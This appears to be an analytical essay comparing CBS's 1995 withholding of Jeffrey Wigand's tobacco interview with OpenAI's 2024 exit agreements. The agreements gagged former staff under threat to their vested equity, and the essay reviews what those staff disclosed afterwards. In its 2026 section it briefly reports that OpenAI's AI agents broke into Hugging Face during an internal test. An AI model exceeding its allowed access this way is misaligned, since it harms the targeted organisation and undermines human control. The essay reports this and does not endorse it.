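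On 6 September CBS's lawyers called Bergman to the company's headquarters, took his notes on Wigand, and told him that the general counsel, Ellen Kaden, was worried about a suit for tortious interference. She wanted the reporting to stop. In twelve years at *60 Minutes*, Bergman had never been to headquarters or heard of the claim. On 12 September, Kaden, Wallace, Bergman, the executive producer Don Hewitt and the president of CBS News, Eric Ober, met to debate how to air the story at less risk. Kaden said she would get a second opinion. The outside lawyer she asked, Cameron DeVore, generally agreed with her that the danger was serious, and on 2 October Kaden decided against running the interview. When Bergman telephoned Ober the next morning, Ober replied, by Bergman's account, "The corporation would not risk its assets on this story."

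For more than five weeks, the public did not know the interview existed. Hewitt hinted at it in a speech on 17 October, but the New York Times broke the story only on 9 November, which may be why Shepard dates the decision itself to that month. On 12 November, *60 Minutes* broadcast a reduced version that named neither Wigand nor his former employer. In it, an unidentified man confirmed that his confidentiality agreement was still in force and said he would bet on a lawsuit. Wallace told viewers that management had given in to "perceived threats of legal action". "Perceived" was accurate, since the Los Angeles Times' *'60 Minutes' Strikes a Match but Blows It Out* noted that the tobacco company had apparently not threatened anyone, and Bergman knew of no contact between Brown & Williamson and CBS about it.

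Four days later the Wall Street Journal revealed that CBS had paid Wigand as a consultant on an earlier story, had agreed to cover his costs in a libel suit, and had promised not to air the interview without his approval. On 17 November the New York Daily News published his allegations from a leaked script and named him. CBS then agreed to protect him against Brown & Williamson's contract claims as well, which it had previously refused to do. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand on 21 November. It did not sue CBS, though LDRC reported three days later that the company was still considering doing so.

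The Journal published Wigand's Mississippi deposition on 26 January 1996, and CBS ran the interview on 4 February in the 60 Minutes broadcast *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996). Wallace explained in the broadcast that the deposition repeated many of the charges Wigand had made to him in August. He said that a lawsuit was "still a possibility" but that CBS could no longer withhold the story.

### How dangerous was the lawsuit?

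Wallace described the lawyers' warning in 1997, in American Masters' *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*. Kaden thought Brown & Williamson might sue CBS for $10 billion to $15 billion. The case would probably go before a jury in Kentucky, a tobacco state, and CBS expected to lose. To appeal, CBS would have to post a bond of a tenth of the amount, up to $1.5 billion. Hewitt had already used the $15 billion figure in his October 1995 speech.

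The estimate still looks high. Damages for interference are meant to compensate the employer for its losses, so Brown & Williamson would have had to persuade a court that one interview had cost it two or three times what Westinghouse was paying for all of CBS. But Texaco's experience had shown that juries could award such sums, and CBS would have had to post the bond before any higher court reviewed the case. A lawyer could sincerely believe that CBS would eventually win and still advise against taking the risk.

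To get another opinion, Wallace gave Lou Dobbs of CNN an outline of the story. Within a day, Dobbs told him that CNN's lawyers would be happy for the network to broadcast it despite the agreement. This shows that not every network was as cautious as CBS, but CNN's lawyers had heard only an outline, and CNN had made no promises to Wigand.

ABC's recent settlement with two tobacco companies made the fear easier to understand. In February 1994, ABC's programme *Day One* reported that Philip Morris spiked its cigarettes with nicotine. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds sued for $10 billion. ABC settled on 21 August 1995. It apologised on air, at half-time of Monday Night Football, for reporting that the companies added significant amounts of nicotine from outside sources, and it agreed to pay their legal fees of about $15 million. CBS's lawyers summoned Bergman sixteen days after the settlement,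 and the participants in the September meeting discussed it.

ABC's settlement showed CBS how hard tobacco companies would fight and how much that could cost. But ABC faced a libel suit and had apologised for a specific claim, while Hewitt believed that nobody could sue *60 Minutes* for libel over the Wigand story. ABC's case therefore did not show that a network could lose on the theory that worried Kaden. ABC may also have had reasons to settle besides the merits, since its parent company had agreed to a $19 billion merger with Disney three weeks earlier.

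### The merger and the Tisch family

Many journalists suspected that CBS dropped the interview to protect its sale to Westinghouse. An 18 October filing listed what CBS executives stood to gain when the sale closed: about $12 million for Tisch, $2.2 million for Peter Lund, who ran the broadcast group, $1.46 million for Ober, and $1.2 million for Kaden. Shepard reports that Kaden, Ober and Lund all took part in the decision to drop the interview. A CBS spokesman told her that the merger had not influenced it.

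Wallace raised the merger with Westinghouse at the meeting of 12 September, and Kaden denied any connection. By 1997 Wallace was sure that the merger had been one of the reasons, but he remembered the talks as coming out later, although CBS had announced the deal two days before he interviewed Wigand. Bergman had more reason than most to blame the executives, yet he conceded that there was "no hard evidence" that the merger money had led anyone to come up with the interference claim. He thought the circumstances were suspicious enough that CBS should have disclosed them. According to him, a draft introduction to the November broadcast disclosed them, but Wallace, Hewitt and Ober agreed to remove the disclosure.

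The merger and the threat of a lawsuit are hard to separate as motives, because a $15 billion claim might have scared Westinghouse off. Even an honest executive with no shares would have wanted to avoid that. The timing counts somewhat against the merger as the main cause. Shareholders approved the sale on 17 November, but CBS waited another eleven weeks to run the interview, until after the Journal had published the deposition. Fear of a lawsuit over publication fits that delay better, since a broadcast does less damage once the secret is out. Wallace remembered management reasoning that Brown & Williamson could no longer sue. Still, Westinghouse would hardly have wanted a huge lawsuit after the sale either.

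The Tisch family's interests in tobacco were more embarrassing. Its company Loews controlled CBS and also owned Lorillard, a cigarette maker. Andrew Tisch, the son of CBS chairman Laurence Tisch, ran Lorillard and was one of the seven chief executives the Justice Department was investigating for possible perjury before Congress. By July 1995 *60 Minutes* knew that Wigand would be a witness in that investigation. In late November reporters learned that Loews had bought six cigarette brands from Brown & Williamson, the company CBS's lawyers were afraid of, in a deal that Bergman valued at $35 million.

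These facts establish a conflict of interest, but the evidence that Tisch acted on it is weak. He said he took no part in the decision. Withholding the interview would not have stopped Wigand from talking to federal investigators, who were the real threat to Andrew Tisch. *60 Minutes* had also aired a critical report on Philip Morris and fire-safe cigarettes in March 1994, when Tisch was already in charge.

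### The indemnity and the promise

Victor Kovner, a New York media lawyer who commented on the affair from outside, thought the public had misunderstood the legal problem. He argued in Frontline's *victor kovner* that a reporter is free to ask a person under a confidentiality agreement to talk, and that no interference claim had ever succeeded where the breach was incidental to gathering news, but that paying a source to break his contract would be different. Wigand's request fell between the two. His lawyer wanted CBS to indemnify him (cover his losses) if Brown & Williamson sued him for breach of the agreement. Kovner thought that agreeing might well have been interference, and that CBS was entitled to refuse. LDRC's reading of the Restatement supports him, because one of its examples of possible interference is a special deal in which the outsider covers the contract-breaker's losses.

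Kovner believed that the handwritten promise kept the interview off the air. CBS had given Wigand control over the broadcast, and he had not yet approved it. In Kovner's view, an honourable news organisation had to wait, and CBS could have told viewers so. By blaming the confidentiality agreement alone, CBS gave the impression that the press could not interview anyone who had signed one, which Kovner thought was false and harmful. He also rejected the theory that Kaden's gains from the merger had affected her advice.

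Bergman later described the promise as a courtesy that gave Wigand no "veto power" over the story. This account is hard to reconcile with his written assurance that CBS would not air the interview without Wigand's permission, and as the note's author he had an obvious interest in playing it down. The Supreme Court had held in *Cohen* that news organisations could be liable for breaking promises to their sources, and LDRC noted that CBS may have been worried about a claim by Wigand himself.

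But the promise cannot explain what CBS's lawyers did. Los Angeles Times' *Warning* reports that Wigand's lawyer said Wigand had not given permission, and that Bergman said he had not yet asked because the story was unfinished. Bergman told Shepard he had planned to spend at least another month on it. If Wigand's consent had been the main obstacle, CBS could have let Bergman finish his reporting and then ask for it. Instead the lawyers ordered him to stop reporting and to have no more contact with Wigand, at one point telling him to leave Wigand's house. Even Kovner called the order "an extreme overreaction". The order makes sense only if the lawyers feared that any further dealings with Wigand would look like encouragement to break his contract.

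The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. CBS could not properly air the interview without Wigand's permission. Wigand had already lost his benefits once, so he was likely to want protection from Brown & Williamson before giving it, and that protection would have most strengthened an interference claim. On this reading, the lawyers' fear was genuine but arose from CBS's particular arrangements with one source. After the Daily News named Wigand, CBS indemnified him anyway and, as Kovner pointed out, was then paying for the consequences of an interview it still had not shown.

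CBS had not always avoided sources because of their contracts. Bergman had known about Wigand's agreement since their first meeting in 1994. In *Lowell Bergman*, a 1997 PBS interview, he compared it to FBI agents' duty of secrecy, which had never stopped him from talking to them. CBS's lawyers and business staff had negotiated Wigand's consulting contract. When Bergman later asked Kaden about confidential information from government agents, she said using it was fine. After her decision, he wrote a memo asking whether reporters now had to avoid anyone who had signed a confidentiality agreement with a large corporation. The only answer he got was that Wigand's was a special case.

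### What viewers could have concluded

In August 1995, *60 Minutes* recorded an interview in which a tobacco executive made serious revelations, but it had not broadcast the interview by October. A viewer that month might have wrongly concluded that no tobacco executive had anything serious to reveal. Even people inside *60 Minutes* were misinformed. On 13 November, the correspondent Morley Safer defended the programme on the talk show *Charlie Rose* and said that nobody had paid the source or promised him anything beyond a chance to speak. He had to apologise when he learned that this was untrue.

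After 12 November viewers knew that CBS was withholding something, but they had heard only one reason. They would have blamed the confidentiality agreement if they believed Wallace's explanation, or greed if they had read about the executives' shares. They would not have known about the promise or the indemnity until the Journal reported them. A publisher's silence is therefore poor evidence of what its source knows, because it can depend on a bond requirement in Kentucky or a producer's handwritten note.

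The affair may also have made insiders' silence harder to interpret. Michael McMenamin, a libel lawyer who thought CBS's lawyers had given ordinary, cautious advice, suggested in Reason's *The Law* that journalists stop asking sources whether they are under contract, since nobody can induce the breach of an agreement they don't know about. This may be good legal advice, but reporters who follow it can no longer tell the public which sources are taking a legal risk, or which former employees refused to talk because of a contract.

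CBS's caution delayed Wigand's story but did not suppress it. The Journal had printed much of the substance by 18 October, in an article that won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Daily News published his main allegations fifteen weeks after he recorded the interview. The case does not show that secrets of this kind always come out. Wigand had already decided to talk, and his account could also reach the public through the Journal, the leaked script and the Mississippi lawsuit. A nervous publisher can't easily silence an insider who is willing to speak elsewhere, whereas DeNoble's silence after 1986 kept his work from the wider public for years. The CBS interview is also famous because it leaked. If other networks have shelved similar interviews and nobody leaked them, histories of the subject do not include them.

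## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

OpenAI gave departing staff a standard exit agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. If they did not sign, OpenAI threatened to take back equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed this on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. A second Vox article, on 22 May, used hundreds of pages of leaked company documents to show how OpenAI got people to sign.

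### From the equity documents to the general release

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which for many of them was worth more than their salaries. Equity "vests", or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule set in the employment contract. People at technology companies generally assume that an employer can't take back vested equity, just as it can't take back salary it has already paid.

OpenAI staff could lose equity that had already vested. They held their equity as units in a holding company. Under that company's founding documents, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

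Vox dates these documents to 10 April 2023. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) has the same date and appears to be one of them. A notice on its title page puts the company's duty to bring about safe and widely beneficial artificial general intelligence ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A source close to OpenAI complained to Vox that documents meant to put this mission first had instead set up several ways to retaliate against departing critics.

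In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily gives up legal claims against the employer, such as claims over unpaid wages or discrimination. A new hire who read that she would one day have to sign one had little reason to worry. OpenAI's *General Release* began with the usual agreement to settle all claims arising from the job and its ending, but it also contained several promises unrelated to legal claims, which *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes.

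The non-disparagement clause barred signers from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The words "reasonably calculated" leave some room for fair comment. The former employee with METR ties had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, but a more cautious signer could not have relied on that reading.

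Signers also promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, founders, suppliers or investors. The LessWrong post at first interpreted this as forbidding anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been under one of the agreements, argued that it was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. His reading is more natural, and the post was updated with a note that its interpretation might be wrong. Anyone who broke the confidentiality or non-disparagement promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

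Finally, the signer had to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Former employees who signed therefore could not warn current staff or tell the public about the terms. One employee who resigned in June 2024 wrote on the company's internal messaging system that he had been "shocked and angered" when the news broke.

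A contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something of value. Companies usually offer severance pay, but according to Vox, OpenAI offered only the equity the person had already vested. A former employee could argue in court that this was not consideration, since the units were already hers. OpenAI could reply that its equity documents had always made the units depend on a release, so she gained something by keeping them. That reply supports the surrender of legal claims much better than it supports the agreement's other terms, because few people would expect a "general release" to include a lifelong ban on criticism. The argument remained theoretical, since OpenAI lifted most of the non-disparagement clauses within a week of the first article.

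### Seven days to sign

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although OpenAI's separation letter allowed 60. One employee asked for another week, and an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". The other asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing could affect their equity, adding that "we're just doing things by the book".

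Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law whether this was normal. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The short deadline probably helped OpenAI as much as the threat did, because a week is little time to find a lawyer and have them read a long contract. A lawyer might have told the departing employees that the agreement was probably unenforceable, which the former employee with METR ties learned only afterwards.

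Most departing employees gave in. One man refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents, which replaced the threat to cancel his units with a threat that he would not be "eligible to participate in future tender events or other liquidity opportunities".

### Why control over sales was enough

Shareholders in a public company such as Google can sell on any trading day, but OpenAI was private and had no plans to list its shares. In practice, its staff had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that OpenAI had held three by the spring of 2024, one in mid-2021, one in spring 2023 and one between November 2023 and March 2024. Staff could not easily give their equity away either. The former employee with METR ties reported that OpenAI had not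 allowed gifts of equity to charity or to a colleague. It sometimes let current staff donate equity, but it did not promise this to people who had left.

A former employee shut out of every tender offer would still own the units but could not sell them. The effect is close to a clawback, though OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity. Exclusion is also easier to carry out, because OpenAI would only have to leave the person out of the offers, without canceling units or suing anyone. The former employee would then have to sue OpenAI, whose documents gave it absolute discretion over who could sell.

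The threat continued after a person signed. The exit paperwork let former staff take part in a sale only if they complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". Someone who had signed and later thought of criticising the company therefore had to consider that OpenAI might exclude them from future sales.

Limits on how much a person could sell lengthened this period. CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each, but former employees could sell only $2 million. If a researcher left with vested units worth $5 million and the price did not change, she would need three rounds to sell them all. OpenAI aimed to hold about one round a year, so her last sale would come about two years after her first. Until then, she could lose whatever she had not yet sold if she published a critical essay. If she had still been employed,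 she could have sold the whole stake in one round, and OpenAI would have had none of it left to withhold.

Former staff also worried about a clause that let OpenAI buy out anyone who had left, at any time, at "fair market value". They had declared a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities each time they received units, and they asked whether OpenAI could now buy the units for nothing. This fear was probably exaggerated, because a value declared on the day of a grant does not determine what the units are worth years later. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

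OpenAI said the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in a tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to keep employees of rival companies in a separate sale, but it does not explain why a person should have to promise not to criticise OpenAI before selling. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so when staff resold their shares.

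Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever carried out the threat. A spokesperson told CNBC in June 2024 that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell equity at the same price, whatever they had signed when they left. If so, nobody had lost a sale by refusing to sign. But OpenAI had threatened to withdraw eligibility, and a departing employee could not know whether it ever had. Daniel Kokotajlo clearly believed the threat. He left without signing and said publicly that he had to surrender what would probably have been a huge sum.

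### What the executives said, and what they had signed

After Piper's first article, a spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on social media on 18 May. He repeated that the company had never taken back vested equity and never would over a refusal to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before he wrote.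 He took the blame for the delay.

These explanations fit badly with the documents that Vox published on 22 May. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the separation letter, which stated plainly that leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The copy published with the release lists Kwon as general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release containing the gag terms. Altman had signed the holding company's documents, and the only three signatures on the page were all his. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into those documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

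Altman may not have read every clause of the agreement he signed to set up a holding company, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have drafted. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because he was a lawyer and the threat was in a letter to an individual employee about that employee's own money. The clause also seems not to have been forgotten, since staff were quoting it to departing employees by email that spring. When one of those employees resisted, somebody at OpenAI replaced the threat with a legally safer one. Vox could not establish who had authorised the change.

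Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back any equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence about whether the threat worked, because the company has almost nobody to punish if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet. Hilton argued, in OpenAI's favour, that enforcing one of these agreements would have looked terrible for the company, so their main effect depended on how restricted each person felt, which outsiders cannot see. Some signers may not have noticed the non-disparagement clause.

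### The lifting and its exceptions

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent its former employees a message, which CNBC saw, promising not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which bar former employees from luring away the company's staff or customers. OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly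 reported that OpenAI was releasing a "majority" of former employees.

OpenAI did not name the people with mutual agreements. Piper wrote in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they included Sutskever and probably the OpenAI employees who had left to lead Anthropic, a rival AI company. Hilton guessed that there were only a handful of others, all senior. The exception covered few people, but they were among those who knew most about how OpenAI was run. If Piper is right, Sutskever, who stayed publicly silent after he resigned, was still bound by his agreement when most of his former colleagues were free to criticise the company.

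The wording of the emails varied. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which states an intention and is not clearly a binding release. It sent others a release, but only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The former employee with METR ties doubted whether even this release had legal force, because the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both parties.

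A person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before it offered equity, noticed that the email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. This meant the person could not safely announce the release, so they asked OpenAI's personnel department for permission and got it. Others may have had the same doubt and never asked.

This confusion led to a public dispute about former employees' silence. The LessWrong post estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements. It found only five who had publicly reported a release, and concluded that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. Piper disagreed. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before OpenAI lifted the restrictions, and all of them had since told her they were free. Many more had confirmed it to her privately. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email,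 apart from those with mutual clauses. People who had left earlier had not reliably received it but could get a release by asking.

Piper's evidence is better, because she had asked people directly. She could still have missed someone too frightened to contact her, though she was the obvious journalist to contact. Hilton offered several reasons why people who had been released might say nothing, including that most do not want to be publicly connected with a controversy and many had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway. The post had warned readers not to mistake silence for contentment, but then seems to have mistaken silence for a sign that people were still under contract.

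OpenAI mainly lifted the ban on criticism. In the reported messages, it did not free former employees to reveal confidential information about its research or safety tests. A former employee could now say that the company was careless, but might still not be free to describe the test result that had convinced her.

OpenAI took longer to give up its power over share sales. In late May a former employee wrote to ask whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances, and by 11 June he had received no answer. Later that month OpenAI changed the rules, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, people who had joined competitors could take part, and OpenAI would no longer force anyone to sell at fair market value. But if sellers offered more shares than investors wanted, current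 employees would still get priority.

Former staff did get to sell shares. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened the rules for a tender offer that December, and that even Anthropic's leaders might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they held. In August 2025, current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of stock, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). In one sale of employees' shares, about 75 people reached the limit of $30 million each, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Few people who signed OpenAI's exit papers before 2024 could have known how much their units would be worth, but they had good reason to think it might be a lot.

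### OpenAI's agreement and Wigand's

| | Wigand and Brown & Williamson | Former staff and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the contract forbade | Disclosing company information | Criticising OpenAI, as well as disclosing company information |
| Penalty | Loss of severance pay and health insurance, and a lawsuit | Loss of vested equity or of the chance to sell it, and unlimited damages |
| Secrecy about the contract | The company treated talk of his severance terms as a breach | The signer could not reveal any of the terms or that the agreement existed |
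| Individual or standard | A second, stricter agreement for him alone | A standard form, with mutual terms for a few |
| Enforcement | The company stopped his benefits and sued him twice | No reported lawsuit or cancellation of equity |
| How it came to light | Through the dispute at CBS in November 1995 | Through Piper's reporting and leaked documents in May 2024 |

Brown & Williamson's restrictions mattered because Wigand knew the company's secrets. OpenAI's clause also restrained people who knew no secrets and only thought the company was badly run. So before May 2024, an outsider could not take a former employee's silence as a sign of general satisfaction, let alone as evidence about a hidden hazard.

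It is hard to say which penalty was harsher. OpenAI's was far larger in dollars, and employees who refused to sign expected to lose much of several years' pay that they had already earned, whereas Wigand's severance was extra money he received in exchange for his promise. But Wigand was out of work and his family depended on the company's health insurance, while many former OpenAI employees could easily find another well-paid job, and some had already sold their equity.

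OpenAI gave much the same form to people who had worked on safety and people who had not, so signing it revealed less about any one person than Wigand's second contract would have revealed about him. OpenAI also banned signers from mentioning the form, which made their silence harder to interpret. Those who kept the promise could not even say that an agreement bound them, whereas DeNoble could tell the FDA that a contract prevented him from answering, and an unnamed Wigand told viewers of *60 Minutes* in November 1995 that his agreement was still in force.

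OpenAI also avoided the kind of lawsuits that made Wigand's contract notorious, which helped keep its own contract out of public view. Departing employees had been signing such agreements since at least 2017, and the threat to their equity dated from 2019, but CNBC credits Vox with first reporting the non-disparagement terms in 2024. If the LessWrong estimate is roughly right, hundreds of people knew something that would embarrass the company, and for years none of them made it public. This weakens the argument that, among so many former employees, somebody would have spoken up about a grave danger. It does not refute that argument, because a threat to people's lives is a much stronger reason to risk millions of dollars than a harsh contract is, and some of the signers had probably never noticed the terms.

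## What OpenAI's former staff said after the restriction was lifted

In late May 2024 OpenAI released most of its former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, so outsiders could test what they had been withholding because of it. If many of them had known of a grave danger and kept quiet mainly because of the non-disparagement clause, at least some should have revealed it in the following months. OpenAI did not release them from their confidentiality agreements, so the test is better at detecting withheld opinions than withheld confidential information.

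### The Right to Warn letter

The first joint statement was the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's release message. It had thirteen signatories.

| Employer | Current or former | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Former | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Current | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Former | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Current | 1 | 0 |

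All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, which might mean that he felt safer than they did, though one person is weak evidence. Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, even though OpenAI had just promised to stop enforcing most of its non-disparagement agreements. They may have distrusted the promise, had one of the mutual agreements it didn't cover, or feared something other than a contract.

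The signatories wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are, but they gave no example. They wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk or punishing critics through their vested equity, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stay protected. Their last and most far-reaching demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Of these protections, someone who knew of a hidden hazard would need this one most, and OpenAI had not granted it when it lifted the non-disparagement clause.

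Platformer found the charges thin and also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their alarm to particular products or decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. A confidentiality agreement is a good reason to leave out a test result or an account of an internal decision, but it hardly excuses a lack of proposals, because a former employee can describe what safe development requires without revealing secrets. However, the letter was about the right to speak, and its signers may have kept to that subject on purpose.

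The complaint about GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing came from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers. It is weak evidence of the effect of lifting the restriction, because he had refused to sign the exit agreement and had chosen to give up his vested equity in order to speak, as VentureBeat reported. He made that decision before he knew that OpenAI would promise not to cancel anyone's units, which reduced what it cost him.

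### Testimony to the Senate

William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, made the most specific disclosure when he testified on 17 September 2024 at a Senate subcommittee hearing on insiders' views of AI. He said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

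Saunders's account fits the hidden-hazard hypothesis better than anything else former staff said after the restriction was lifted. People inside the company knew of a serious weakness while OpenAI was telling the public that it took security seriously. The danger was smaller than it may sound, though, because anyone could already use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. A thief would mainly have gained a copy without OpenAI's controls. Saunders also described the weaknesses in the past tense and did not claim that anyone had exploited them.

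He had signed the Right to Warn letter in June, and it contained nothing like this. The letter was vague even though at least one of its signatories had something concrete to tell. Like the tobacco scientists, he gave details to legislators who had asked for them. He had resigned in February 2024, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, when OpenAI was still using the old exit papers.

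Most of his testimony criticised the company's conduct. He accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting product launches ahead of rigorous testing. The Superalignment team, which had worked on how to control AI systems that can deceive their supervisors, no longer existed. He said its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also testified. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she concentrated on the gap between how people inside the leading companies talk about AI and how the public does.

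### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, later sued it for abandoning that mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a statement of views from people who are not parties to the case. Most had worked in safety research or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Four had also signed the Right to Warn letter under their own names.

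The brief was mainly about broken commitments. OpenAI planned to hand control of its business to a for-profit company and leave the nonprofit as a shareholder. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* sets out the former employees' objections. OpenAI had promised in its charter that in some circumstances it would stop competing with another safety-minded project and help it instead. The former employees argued that shareholders in control would want OpenAI to keep competing. They also wrote that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people worried about safety, some of whom had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, published separately that spring, made a similar argument based on the company's founding documents.

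These complaints are serious, but they do not concern a hidden danger. OpenAI had announced the plan in December 2024, and anyone could compare it with the published charter. The former staff added evidence about how the company had used its promises.

One of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, went further in a sworn declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees about his part in the exit agreements. The old non-disparagement clause would have forbidden such statements. Markov's job at a competitor is a reason for caution, but he also told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

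OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change. The judge later refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions then before her. She did not rule on whether the claims were true.

### Statements in 2026

Former staff spoke out again in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test that July. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. On 5 October he and Kokotajlo testified at a New York City Council hearing. Coxon called the industry "extremely reckless" and thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

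Later that month David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic about why he had quit OpenAI. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that in three and a half years there he had helped draft the company's policy on dangerous capabilities and had overseen the safety reports for twelve launches. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems first and strengthening safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Few people were better placed to know whether the safety reports had left out something alarming. Newspaper accounts of his essay describe a hurried culture and mention no concealed result. This is slight evidence that those twelve launches had no hidden hazard, but a departing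 employee could not safely have published a concealed result anyway.

Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in Time that he saw about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. The Financial Express article *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports his essay alongside Robinson's and adds that Anthropic had recently put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Irving and Coxon were making forecasts about future systems. An insider's forecast may deserve attention, but it does not reveal a hidden hazard when a leading company publishes a similar one.

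Three more critics, the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, left because OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, describes the letter they then sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do. They also alleged that OpenAI had dismissed them on a pretext. The company denied this and said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information.

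### What the statements alleged

| Statement | Criticism of conduct | Broken commitments | Specific undisclosed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Contracts that block warnings | None | None |
| Kokotajlo in the New York Times, June 2024 | A reckless race | None reported | GPT-4 released in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time |
| Saunders to the Senate, September 2024 | Launches put ahead of testing, too few resources for safety | None | Security weak enough for engineers to steal GPT-4 |
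| Brief in Musk's lawsuit, April 2025 | Dishonesty about the exit agreements | Nonprofit control, the charter, promises to recruits | None reported |
| Coxon and Kokotajlo in New York, October 2026 | A careless culture | None reported | None reported |
| Robinson's essay, October 2026 | Launches too fast for proper care | None reported | None reported |
| Three dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Dismissals on a pretext | Fear of a retreat from outside evaluation | None reported |

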